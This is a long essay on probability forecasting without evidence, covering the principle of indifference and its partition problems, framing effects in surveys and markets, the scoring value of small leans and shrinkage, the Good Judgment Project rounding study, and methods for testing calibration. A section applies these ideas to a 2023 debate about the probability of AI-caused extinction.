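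The theorem doesn't determine which forecast within the range to report. Worst-case reasoning leads to 30 percent, the end nearest to 50, although 20 percent may look more natural. Reporting 30 percent instead of 20 lowers the expected penalty by 0.01 if the true rate is 30 percent but raises it by 0.03 if the true rate is 10 percent. A forecaster who always made this choice would also be badly calibrated if the true rates usually fell near the middle of her ranges, because floods would happen about 20 percent of the time when she said 30.

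### Caution or evidence?

Pettigrew, in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, bases the principle on accuracy rather than practical losses. He argues that people who don't yet have evidence should divide their degrees of belief equally among the possibilities. As *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) points out, his argument relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The argument needs a rule like this because a proper score doesn't determine what people should believe.

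Maximin is a very cautious rule, and its answer also depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. If a forecaster weights the squared error four times as heavily when a flood happens as when it doesn't, she minimizes her worst-case error score by reporting 67 percent. That scoring rule isn't proper, but it shows that maximin leads to 50 percent only if both kinds of error are weighted equally.

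Williamson thinks that this sort of argument can't show that equal probabilities are more accurate. Without evidence, any probabilities are consistent with what we know, even ones that give a possibility no chance. The principle of indifference goes well beyond the evidence, so he defends it only as a way of limiting practical losses. I find this persuasive. A forecaster who gives equal chances because she knows nothing is choosing how to handle risk, and her users shouldn't treat the number as information about the river.

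Indifference can also prevent her from learning. Suppose she has no records and gives equal probability to each of the eight possible sequences of flood and no flood over the next three winters. If the first two winters bring floods, the two remaining sequences are still equally likely, so her forecast for the third winter is 50 percent, the same as at the start. A longer run of floods would not have changed it. Wayne Myrvold raised this problem for Pettigrew's argument in *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) and concluded that anyone who thinks we should be able to learn from experience has grounds to reject such extreme caution. Laplace had avoided the problem by treating every possible rate, instead of every sequence, as equally likely, which also gave him a rule for events that have not yet happened.

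In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2022) no longer requires people to start from equal probabilities. He still permits it, though he dislikes the consequences for learning.

### By 2030 or not

Suppose someone asks whether an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of 2030, and the forecaster knows only that one will pass it at some point from 2027 to 2046. If she divides the possibilities into "by 2030" and "later" and treats them as equally likely, her answer is 50 percent. With the same knowledge of AI, she could instead divide the 20 years into five equally likely four-year periods. The first ends in 2030, so her answer would be 20 percent.

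She can't avoid the problem by always using two categories. That rule gives 50 percent to both "by 2030" and "by 2034", so she would have to believe that the test can't happen in the four years between. The worst-case proof doesn't help either, because it assumes that the categories are already fixed. With "flood" and "no flood", the safest forecast gives floods 50 percent. If floods are split into minor and major ones, the safest forecast gives floods a total of two thirds.

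Measured quantities cause the same trouble, even when nobody divides them into categories. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes of unknown size. Suppose the sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is less than 2 centimetres is one third. But a side under 2 centimetres means a face area under 4 square centimetres, and if all areas between 1 and 16 square centimetres are equally likely, the chance is one fifth. If all volumes between 1 and 64 cubic centimetres are equally likely, it is one ninth.

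This matters for forecasts of when something will be finished. Suppose two forecasters claim to know only that a project will take between two and ten years at a steady pace. The first treats every duration as equally likely and gives the project a 50 percent chance of finishing within six years. The second treats every speed as equally likely, from a tenth to a half of the project per year. Finishing within six years takes a speed of at least a sixth of the project per year, so the second forecaster gives it an 83 percent chance.

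Jaynes replied that people should be indifferent between equivalent problems rather than between outcomes. If the problem doesn't specify whether to measure the cube by length, area or volume, the answer should be the same for all three. It is the same if the probability of a range depends only on the ratio between its ends, so that sides from 1 to 2 centimetres are as likely as sides from 2 to 4. The answer for the cube is then one half on every measure, and both forecasters of the project say 68 percent.

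Jaynes's solution makes assumptions about the factory or the project that ignorance can't justify. For example, if a worker sets the machine by choosing side lengths at random, the right answer for the cube is one third. The method also fails if the smallest possible side is zero, because the probabilities then add up to infinity.

Keynes forbade using the principle when one of the alternatives can be split into smaller ones of the same kind. This rules out applying it to "by 2030" and "later", since "later" contains many more periods like the first. But it gives forecasters of dates no answer, because any period can be divided further. Williamson limits his argument to a finite list of the most detailed possibilities a person can express. That gives one answer per person, but two people with the same evidence and different vocabularies can still disagree, like the two versions of the cancer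 patient. None of these replies provides a way to choose the right categories from ignorance alone.

### When people see different categories

In 2003, the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested whether wording alone could change how people divide up the possibilities. They asked some participants for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two outcomes. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which describes the same event but suggests seven outcomes. Across three such questions, 19 percent of answers to the first wording were one half, compared with 8 percent for the second. Only 19 percent of answers to the first wording were an equal share of the longer list, such as one seventh for Sunday, compared with 49 percent for the second.

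These experiments had only 42 to 144 participants each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans. The table gives the median answers and the answer indifference gives for the longer list.

| Event | Yes-or-no wording | Wording that suggests a longer list | Indifference over the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
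| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 23.75% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM rises most of the 30 Dow Jones stocks | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant, K.T., gets a job offer | 70% | 50% | 10% |

The second wording raised answers to the weekday question, as expected if people treated the seven days as equally likely. If that wording simply made events sound less likely, it should have lowered these answers too. The effects were weaker than in 2003, and the stock question showed no reliable difference. Ding and Feldman also found no consistent support for the original result that wording changed people's willingness to bet on a stock.

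Few people answered 50 percent by default. Even with the yes-or-no wording about Sunday, 34 percent of participants answered within five points of one seventh, and only 19 percent within five points of one half. The wording shifts some people's answers, and it probably matters more when the full list of possibilities is less obvious than the seven days of the week.

The job question is more worrying because it came with a base rate. Participants read that the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, then read part of a recommendation letter that described K.T. as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. To raise the probability from 10 percent to 70, the letter would need a likelihood ratio of 21, about the same as the positive glaucoma scan. Ding and Feldman report that the medians in the 2003 experiment were 40 percent with one wording and 23 percent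 with the other. Like the sketch of Dick the engineer, the letter drew attention away from the base rate, and the wording then moved the answer by another 17 to 20 points.

One explanation is that people combine what they know with a starting assumption that all the listed options are equally likely. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a mathematical model of this kind. As a simple illustration, suppose someone recalls ten summer weeks, in two of which Sunday was the hottest day, and adds one imaginary week for each option. With two options they get 3/12, or 25 percent, and with seven they get 3/17, or 18 percent. If they recalled 100 weeks with 20 hot Sundays, the answers would be 21 and 20 percent. The number of categories therefore has the most effect on people who know the least, who are also most likely to rely on indifference. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise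 probabilities* reports that the number of categories also affects people's answers when they give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

The effect persists in markets, even though traders can profit from each other's mistakes. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and their colleagues studied a two-hour laboratory market and a market on basketball and World Cup results that ran for several weeks. In both, splitting an event into parts raised its total price and merging the parts lowered it. Outside their experiments, they found less direct evidence of the same pattern in markets for economic statistics and in 6.3 million starts by racehorses. Bettors overrated long shots more when the field was small, according to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*. The researchers accept that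 other theories might explain any one of these four results, but they know of none that explains them all.

The answer options in a forecasting survey can therefore affect the forecasts it collects. Respondents will probably assign more probability to "before 2030" when the other options are "2030 to 2040" and "after 2040" than when the later years are split into decades. If they have little other information, the difference could be mostly due to the survey designer's choice of options.

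### Bloxors and extinction

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about how to treat ignorance when the stakes are high. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observes that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring. He thinks the right response to predictions that AI will destroy humanity is "radical agnosticism". He writes that such a catastrophe is a distant possibility, like every other specific future people might imagine.

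Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had gone from "nobody knows" to "it will be fine". Alexander thinks that people who are completely uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50 percent, and that any other number needs a specific argument. But if nobody has evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects that it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33 percent.

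The two examples are consistent because Alexander knows what kind of claim is being made about the drug and can compare it with similar ones, but he has no such knowledge about bloxors. Even for bloxors, 50 percent works only for one question at a time, because a person who gave it to every sentence they didn't understand would soon contradict themselves. If "bloxors are greeblic" and "bloxors are plonkish" each get 50 percent, then "bloxors are greeblic and plonkish" can also get 50 percent only if the first two are either both true or both false.

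The claim about extinction is more like the drug example than the bloxor example because everyone understands what it means, but it is hard to choose what to compare it with. Alexander imagines an opponent who counts about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and gets a base rate near zero. He answers with about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, and gets a rate near 100 percent. Bloggers call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Giving the two classes equal weight would produce 50 percent, but only until someone thought of a third class, so the partition problem would return with reference classes in place of outcomes.

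Alexander also argues against the idea that extinction must be unlikely because it is one scenario among many. He lists ways that a visit from an alien spaceship might go, most of them harmless, and notes that someone could make the danger look as small as they liked by adding more harmless ones. He is right that the scenarios aren't equally specific or equally likely. But "extinction" and "no extinction" aren't equally specific either, so total uncertainty supports his default of 50 percent no more than it supports 1 percent.

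Cowen has a better argument than the one Alexander attributes to him. He points out that it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a changed world would work. People who think about AI for a long time will therefore imagine more disasters than successes, whether or not disaster is likely. This means the existence of many frightening stories has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and someone who becomes more worried with each new story is treating weak evidence as strong.

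He also argues that the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, so refusing AI would exchange one set of unknown dangers for another. This argument doesn't require the probability of extinction to be close to zero. It is a fair reply to anyone who treats the present as a safe alternative, though a large enough risk from AI would still outweigh it.

Neither argument justifies Cowen's "distant", however. Discounting the frightening stories returns a person to whatever probability they had before hearing them, and Cowen doesn't say what that should be or why. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he asks the worriers for a more convincing case. That puts the burden of proof on them but doesn't give a probability. Alexander is right that a low number needs an argument too. He gives little support for 33 percent in this post, but he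 states a number that others can dispute.

### Where equal chances are right

A forecaster should assign equal probabilities when she has the same evidence about every outcome. A fair die is the obvious case, but the outcomes don't have to be alike. If seven horses of very different quality are about to race and she knows them only by randomly assigned numbers, she should give each a one-in-seven chance of winning, because shuffling the numbers wouldn't change her evidence. Once she sees the horses, she has different evidence about each and should change her forecast. Equal probabilities are wrong for "flood" and "no flood" because records show that one happens far more often than the other. They are also wrong for "by 2030" and "later" because "later" covers more time.

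A forecaster can also build categories that are equally frequent, as climate forecasters do. The river forecaster could list the highest water level in each of the past 100 winters and ask whether next winter's will be above the median. Half the past winters were above it, so with no useful indicator she can say 50 percent on the basis of a base rate rather than ignorance. That forecast wouldn't help the council much, because the town floods only when the water tops the embankment, which happens in one winter in five.

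## When is a small lean worth stating?

Suppose the river forecaster puts the chance of a flood this winter at 25 percent, five points above the historical rate. Leaving out those five points would hardly affect her Brier score. To see by how much, let p be the true probability, meaning how often floods follow evidence like hers, and let q be the probability she reports. If the flood comes, her penalty is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, her penalty is q². On average she can expect

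p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the penalty she would get even if she reported the correct probability, because she can't know whether the flood will come. The second is the extra penalty for reporting q instead of p. If the true chance of an event is 55 percent and she says 50, the first term is 0.2475 and the second is 0.0025, so leaving out the lean makes her expected score 1 percent worse. An error of ten points would add four times as much to the penalty.

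The logarithmic score gives a similar answer in the middle of the scale. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, in units called nats. Saying 50 when the truth is 55 costs an extra

0.55 × ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.005 nats,

on a base of 0.69. The two scores differ near the ends of the scale. If the forecaster says 1 percent when the truth is 6, the extra Brier cost is still 0.0025, but the logarithmic cost is 0.059 nats, almost twelve times as much as before.

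Under either score, the extra penalty is zero only when q equals p. The forecaster doesn't know p, but she can do the same calculation with her own belief. If she believes the probability is 55 percent, she expects to lose 0.0025 by reporting 50 percent. If she believes it is 51 percent, she expects to lose 0.0001. Both scores are strictly proper, so she expects to do best by reporting the lean she holds, however small.

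### What five points are worth to the council

Suppose a flood would do $100,000 of damage and sandbags would prevent all of it. A town council should buy the sandbags if they cost less than the probability of a flood times $100,000. If they cost $22,000, the council won't buy them on a forecast of 20 percent. If the true chance is 25 percent, that decision loses the council $3,000 on average. If the sandbags cost $15,000 or $40,000, the council makes the same decision whether the forecast is 20 or 25 percent, so the more accurate forecast saves no money.

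If the price of sandbags is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000, there is a 5 percent chance that it falls between $20,000 and $25,000. When it does, the average loss is $2,500, so leaving out the lean costs $125 on average. That is half of 0.05² times the amount at stake, and 0.05² is the increase in expected Brier score. For users whose costs are spread evenly, the average loss is therefore proportional to that increase. The loss is small because a small lean changes few users' decisions, and those users don't lose much without it.

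Small leans are worth more to someone who can use them repeatedly. A gambler who knows an event has a 55 percent chance and can bet on it at even odds grows her money fastest by staking a tenth of it each time. The logarithmic growth rate is 0.005 per bet, which equals the expected logarithmic-score penalty for reporting 50 percent instead of 55. After 100 bets, her typical gain is about 65 percent.

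### Leans that are partly wrong

In practice, a forecaster perceives a lean that is partly error:

perceived lean = true lean + error.

The true lean is the difference between the true probability and the reference, which could be the base rate or equal chances. Assume that the true leans and the errors each average zero over many forecasts, and that they are unrelated. Let T be the variance of the true leans and S the variance of the errors. If the forecaster reports a fraction k of every lean she perceives, her average extra Brier cost is

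(1 − k)²T + k²S.

Reporting no lean gives a loss of T and reporting the full lean gives a loss of S, so the full lean is better than none only if S is smaller than T. The best fraction of the lean to report is k = T/(T + S), which gives a loss of TS/(T + S). This is less than either T or S as long as her leans contain both truth and error.

The table assumes that true leans have a standard deviation of six points, so T is 0.0036.

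| Standard deviation of errors | Best fraction | Cost of no lean | Cost of full lean | Cost of best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.80 | 0.0036 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 |
| 6 points | 0.50 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0018 |
| 8 points | 0.36 | 0.0036 | 0.0064 | 0.0023 |

If the reference in the last row is 50 percent, a forecaster who perceives a ten-point lean should report 53.6 percent, not 60. Over many forecasts, reporting her leans in full would give her an average score of 0.2528, which is worse than the 0.2500 she would get by saying 50 percent every time. Because her leans contain real information, reporting the shrunken leans would improve her average to 0.2487.

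Shrinking a perceived lean is compatible with the advice that a forecaster report any lean she really holds. If she knows that her first impressions tend to overshoot, then when she perceives a ten-point lean, she believes in one of 3.6 points. If her forecast already allows for the overshoot, she shouldn't shrink it again.

Few forecasters know T and S. Someone without a track record could report half of every perceived lean, which gives a loss of (T + S)/4. This is better than reporting no lean unless S is at least three times T, and better than reporting the full lean unless T is at least three times S. Half is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who thinks her leans carry some information but doesn't know how much.

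With enough past forecasts, she can estimate the best fraction as the slope of a line fitted to outcomes against stated leans. Wilks measured this slope for the American seasonal outlooks. If forecasters report their perceived leans in full, the slope is T/(T + S), which can't exceed 1. He found a slope of about 3 for warm seasons with a neutral Pacific, which suggests that forecasters had already shrunk their leans, and by far too much.

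Climate forecasters use this method to correct computer models. *The Probability Anomaly Correlation and Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts* (van den Dool, 2017) presents ordinary regression as a direct way to minimise the Brier score, and applies it to a model's seasonal forecasts of sea surface temperature. NOAA (2023) describes the same kind of correction for a group of models. The correction moves a model's probabilities closer to one third where its past skill doesn't justify the difference, and it improved both Brier skill and reliability.

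Shrinking helps less, or even does harm, when the reference itself is wrong, as one third was for warm seasons in 1995–98.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Rounding past forecasts can test whether small leans contain more truth than error. Rounding 55 percent to 50, for example, removes a lean of five points. On average, removing such leans should improve the score if they are mostly error and worsen it if they are mostly true.

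Friedman, Baker and colleagues ran this test in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From 2011 to 2015, the project's 1,832 volunteers gave probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions on world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed.

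The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. They chose the bins to imitate the language of US intelligence reports. They used two bins for phrases such as "we judge", which indicate only that something is probably true, three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for official lists of probability words. The seven bins were either equal in width or, in the 2015 version, narrower at the ends and around 50 percent. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score after rounding.

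| Forecasters | Seven bins (2015 version) | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers each year. Their losses are so large partly because they are expressed as percentages. If someone gives a 2 percent chance to an event that doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0004. With two bins, the forecast becomes 25 percent and the penalty 0.0625, more than 150 times as large. A few such questions can dominate an average. On the median question, two bins raised the superforecasters' score by 142 percent, and the 2015 version raised it by 1.7 percent.

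For small leans, the results from the middle of the scale matter most. The next table shows average losses with seven equal bins, grouped by where the forecast started.

| Forecast before rounding | Everyone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 43–56% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% | 85.8% |

Friedman and colleagues say that their main finding doesn't depend on extreme forecasts. Rounding did reduce average accuracy in every part of the scale, but for superforecasters most of the loss was at the ends of the scale. In the middle, the loss of 1.3 percent for all forecasters is close to the 1 percent that the formula gives for rounding a correct 45 or 55 to 50. Small departures from 50 percent were therefore worth stating even for ordinary forecasters, although the gain in accuracy was small.

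Ordinary forecasters had more trouble with extreme probabilities. Rounding their forecasts at the ends of the scale improved the Brier score by 0.5 percent on the median question, and it also improved the logarithmic score on average. Some of them were probably overconfident, and rounding made their forecasts less extreme. The researchers had anticipated this possibility, since overconfidence is the best argument for using coarse categories.

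The test has limits as evidence about leans from a base rate. It measured leans from the midpoint of each bin, so a forecast of 45 percent counts as a lean even if 45 percent is the historical rate. The researchers also rounded the volunteers' numerical forecasts afterwards instead of asking some volunteers to forecast in words. Because the questions closed within the study period, the results don't cover forecasts several years ahead.

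### How fine is useful?

Friedman and colleagues also tried to measure how many categories forecasters could use. For each question, they looked for the smallest number of equal bins at which rounding the forecasts no longer caused a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. This number averaged 6.1 across 375 questions and exceeded seven for 42 percent of them. When they repeated the test for each person, superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. One of their regressions estimated about 3.6 bins for a man of average age and accuracy who wasn't a superforecaster.

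A person with a short record could make useful distinctions that the test misses, so the results don't show that ordinary forecasters should use four numbers. The test detects smaller losses when it has more forecasts to work with, and people who answered more questions scored higher on it. The researchers say they can't tell how much of this came from experience and how much from the larger sample.

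The formula for rounding loss has no natural cutoff either. If a forecaster is calibrated and her forecasts are spread evenly, rounding them into B equal bins adds about 1/(12B²) to her Brier score. That is 0.0093 for three bins, 0.0017 for seven and 0.0007 for eleven. The loss falls quickly but never reaches zero, so any cutoff depends on how much loss someone is willing to accept. The essay *precision of sets of forecasts*, on the forum LessWrong, tries to measure precision by how much random noise can be added to forecasts before their score worsens. A reader made the same point in response, suggesting that such a measure needs a setting for acceptable loss.

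Forecasters can make small leans more useful by reducing their errors. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to an hour of training in probability. After allowing for accuracy, these volunteers could use about two thirds of a bin more than the others, and those assigned to teams gained about half a bin. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no clear difference. *Bias, Information, Noise* describes a model that separates these three influences on accuracy, and a presentation of its results from the business school INSEAD (2023) concludes that training worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

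Averaging several people's forecasts does the same. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found this with data from geopolitical tournaments in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. In the earlier example, the errors had a standard deviation of eight points. Averaging four forecasters with independent errors would reduce that to four. The best fraction of the lean to report would rise from 0.36 to 0.69, and even reporting the full lean would now be better than reporting none. Real forecasters read much of the same news, so their errors are correlated and the gain is smaller.

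If each of the four had already shrunk her own lean to 0.36, their average would be too cautious, and whoever combined the forecasts should nearly double the lean. The Good Judgment Project won its tournament with a method of this kind, which pooled the forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result further from 50 percent.

### Thirty-nine percent on a map

Suppose the true probabilities across a region are 39 percent for above normal, 33.3 for near normal and 27.7 for below normal. Under the 40 percent rule that van den Dool described, forecasters at the Climate Prediction Center would mark the region EC (equal chances). On the three-category Brier score, the extra cost of reporting one third each is

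(0.39 − 0.333)² + 0² + (0.277 − 0.333)² ≈ 0.006.

An equal-chances forecast always scores 0.667, so leaving out the lean makes the score about 1 percent worse. If near normal stays at 33.3 percent, the difference in score rises to about 0.009 when the favoured category is just below 40 percent. If the unstated leans were spread evenly between zero and the threshold, the average difference would be about 0.003.

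Hiding the 39 percent worsens the logarithmic score by about 0.01 nats. There is an argument for judging simplified forecasts by that score. *The embarrassment of false predictions*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, reports that Reimar Leike and Torsten Enßlin showed two requirements are enough to decide how good a simplification is. The first is that people should communicate the exact probabilities whenever they can. The second is that only the probability given to the event that happened should count, which is true of the logarithmic score but not of the three-category Brier score.

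A one percent difference can matter in seasonal forecasting, where forecasts are often only a few percent better than the base rate. In *How much does simplification of probability forecasts reduce forecast quality?*, Doblas-Reyes, Coelho and Stephenson (2008) examined retrospective forecasts for 1981–2005 from a European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts model. The forecasts gave the probability that summer temperatures in the tropics would fall in the warmest third, and their Brier score was 11 percent better than that of the base rate. Sorting the probabilities into five categories removed 17 percent of that advantage, and sorting them into two removed 56 percent. With fewer than seven categories, the researchers could no longer be confident that the forecasts were better than the base rate.

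Most of that loss was in resolution, because the simplified forecasts no longer separated years with different chances of warmth. The study coarsened the whole scale, so its percentages don't apply directly to a rule that hides only weak leans. But weak leans are common in seasonal forecasting, and hiding them could remove much of the limited information forecasters have.

Forecasters still have reasons to simplify. Doblas-Reyes and colleagues mention smoothing the probabilities and avoiding nearly empty categories. The European Centre's maps had seven categories, including one from 20 to 40 percent, so a reader couldn't tell a 39 percent chance of warmth from a 21 percent one. A map with fewer colours is easier to read, and many readers only want to know where the strong signals are. However, a map can use a pale colour for weak leans, or show the number when someone clicks on a place, without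 making the strong signals harder to find.

False precision is another concern. *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that some experts feel being explicit about uncertainty conveys more precision than they have. Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook on intelligence Friedman and colleagues quote, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction. The worry is reasonable, since a reader who sees "53.6 percent" may think it was carefully calculated. But rounding to the nearest five percentage points removes most of this problem, and in the middle of the scale it worsens a calibrated forecaster's score by only about 0.0002 on average. Changing 39 percent to 33.3 percent doesn't make the forecast look less precise, and it moves the number further from what the forecaster believes.

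The best argument for a threshold is that some people will act on any colour they see. A grower might buy shade netting whenever her region is coloured for warmth, although the netting pays for itself only if the chance of a warm season is above 45 percent. If forecasters colour the region when the chance is 35 percent, she wastes money she would have kept had they left it white. But she would also waste money at 41 percent, when the old rule would still colour the region. Another grower, whose netting pays for itself at 36 percent, would miss a worthwhile purchase if the region were left white at 39 percent.

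A threshold works best when most users should start acting at about the same probability. This can be true of severe weather, for which the UK Met Office issued early warnings when the chance of an extreme event exceeded 60 percent. It is much less likely for a seasonal outlook, whose readers include farmers, power companies and water managers whose costs differ widely. They need the probability so they can apply their own thresholds.

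Forecasters might also use a threshold because they don't trust their small leans. Shrinking every lean is a better remedy, because large leans worsen the score most when reported in full. With the eight-point errors from the earlier example, a perceived lean of five points should be shrunk to about two, and one of fifteen to about five. Compared with reporting the shrunken leans, reporting the five-point lean in full worsens the score by 0.001, and reporting the fifteen-point lean in full worsens it by 0.009. Dropping every lean below seven points avoids the smaller loss but not the larger one.

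## How strictly can calibration be tested near the neutral value?

A forecaster has to compare her past forecasts with what happened to learn whether her leans are too large or her neutral forecasts are right. She can do this for the whole record, for each probability she has stated, or for each kind of case. Finer comparisons catch errors that coarser ones miss, but they need far more forecasts.

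The least she can ask is that her forecasts are right on average:

average stated probability = share of cases in which the event happened.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows how little this guarantees. Suppose the river forecaster draws ten past winters at random each autumn and reports the share that had floods. Her forecasts will average 20 percent, which is correct, but she will say 10 percent in some years and 40 percent in others. Since her forecast depends only on the draw, the river floods in 20 percent of winters whether she says 10 percent or 40 percent.

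She can also fit a line to outcomes against stated probabilities, as Wilks did for the seasonal outlooks, and check that its slope is 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Calibration*, a guide to testing medical risk models, that this isn't enough either. Suppose a forecaster says 20, 50 and 80 percent equally often, and the events follow 25, 40 and 85 percent of the time. Her 50 percent forecasts are ten points too high, but the fitted line still lies exactly on the diagonal because the smaller errors at the ends offset that one. Checking only the average and the slope would therefore miss the error at the neutral value.

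To catch it, the forecaster has to be right at each stated probability:

P(event | stated probability = v) = v, for every v she uses.

For yes-or-no questions, this covers the whole forecast, since the probability of "no" follows from the probability of "yes". With three categories, the numbers can be right one at a time and wrong together. The stricter requirement is

P(category k happens | the whole forecast) = probability the forecast gives to k, for every k.

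Resin and colleagues construct six forecasts that pass the looser test but fail this one. Here they are with temperature labels added. All six occur equally often.

| Forecast (cold / middle / warm) | What follows (cold / middle / warm) |
|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| 40 / 20 / 40 | 20 / 20 / 60 |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 10 / 60 / 30 |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
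| 20 / 20 / 60 | 30 / 10 / 60 |

A 40 percent chance of cold appears in two rows. Cold follows 60 percent of the time in one and 20 percent in the other, so the average matches the stated 40 percent. Every other probability in the table also matches its average frequency. But someone who receives the forecast 40/40/20 would believe that cold and middling seasons are equally likely, when cold ones are three times as likely.

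Many people use an even weaker test and check only the favoured category. In another of Resin and colleagues' examples, a forecaster always gives three categories probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent, and they occur 40, 50 and 10 percent of the time. She passes this test because the first category occurs as often as she forecast, even though the second is more likely.

The strictest requirement adds that the forecast must be right within every group of cases on some list:

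P(category k happens | the whole forecast, case in group S) = probability the forecast gives to k, for every S on the list.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no version of this multicalibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it to stop algorithms from being accurate overall but wrong about particular groups of people. For a forecaster without a signal, the relevant group is the cases with a neutral indicator. In the earlier example of 200 seasons, the event followed only 30 percent of neutral readings. A forecaster who gave the base rate of 42.5 percent every season would be calibrated overall, but her forecasts would be 12.5 points too high for seasons with a neutral indicator.

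### Strict by whose definition?

"Strictly calibrated" has no agreed meaning. Van Calster and colleagues call a medical model strongly calibrated if its risks are right for every combination of patient characteristics, a goal they consider utopian. They call it moderately calibrated if it is right at each stated probability. Resin and colleagues treat the joint requirement as the strongest because they deliberately leave out all information except forecasts and outcomes. They also complain of a "perplexing variety of names". For example, an influential machine-learning paper used "perfect calibration" for the check on the favoured category alone. Some researchers use "marginal calibration" to mean being right on average, while others use it to mean being right category by category.

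A claim that neutral forecasts are strictly calibrated is of little use until its author specifies the groups of forecasts over which calibration was checked. Events to which a forecaster assigns 50 percent might happen half the time overall, but more or less often than that when she chose 50 percent because her indicator was neutral.

### Diagrams without bins

A forecaster who uses only a few round numbers can count how often events followed each one. With many different numbers, she has to group them before drawing a reliability diagram, and the grouping can determine what the diagram shows. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) showed this in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. Sorting the same forecasts into 9, 10 and 11 equal bins produced three very different diagrams.

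Their alternative derives the bins from the data, so nobody has to choose their number or edges. It assumes that events don't become rarer as the stated probability rises. The method starts with the observed frequency at each stated probability, from lowest to highest. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two groups, and it repeats this until the frequencies never fall. If it rained on five of the ten days with a 40 percent forecast and on three of the ten with a 50 percent forecast, the two groups become a single bin of 20 days, with rain on 40 percent of them.

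At Niamey, the method put every forecast between 40 and 81 percent from the European Centre's main system into one bin, in which it rained 48 percent of the time. That figure describes the whole bin, so it doesn't show whether a forecast of 50 percent was well calibrated, and 86 days were too few to separate forecasts of 50 percent from forecasts of 80 percent.

The assumption behind the method may also fail at the neutral value. If some forecasters say 50 percent when they have no idea, and most of their questions are about rare events, then events could follow a forecast of 50 percent less often than a forecast of 40 percent. Merging the groups would partly hide this dip, which is the error the tester is looking for. A long flat stretch around 50 percent in the diagram is a warning sign and a reason to check the raw counts.

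Another method needs neither bins nor this assumption. *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects* describes sorting the forecasts from lowest to highest and keeping a running total of outcome minus stated probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, the total should stay near zero throughout. If the event follows 60 of 100 forecasts of 50 percent, the total rises by about ten over those forecasts.

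### Passing is not proof

All these diagrams vary by chance, so statisticians add bands to show how much. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan offer two kinds. Consistency bands surround the diagonal and show how far a calibrated forecaster's diagram would typically stray from it. Confidence bands surround the estimated curve and show where the true curve probably lies. With few forecasts, both kinds can be so wide that almost any forecaster would seem calibrated.

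Formal significance tests have the same weakness. The best known in medicine, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, sorts forecasts into bins and measures the total discrepancy between forecasts and outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because it often misses real errors and its result doesn't show their kind or size. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) report in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* that with very large samples the test rejects practically every model, including good ones. In their example, a model of the risk of low birth weight, the test clearly rejected calibration even though the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration, lay entirely inside their confidence band.

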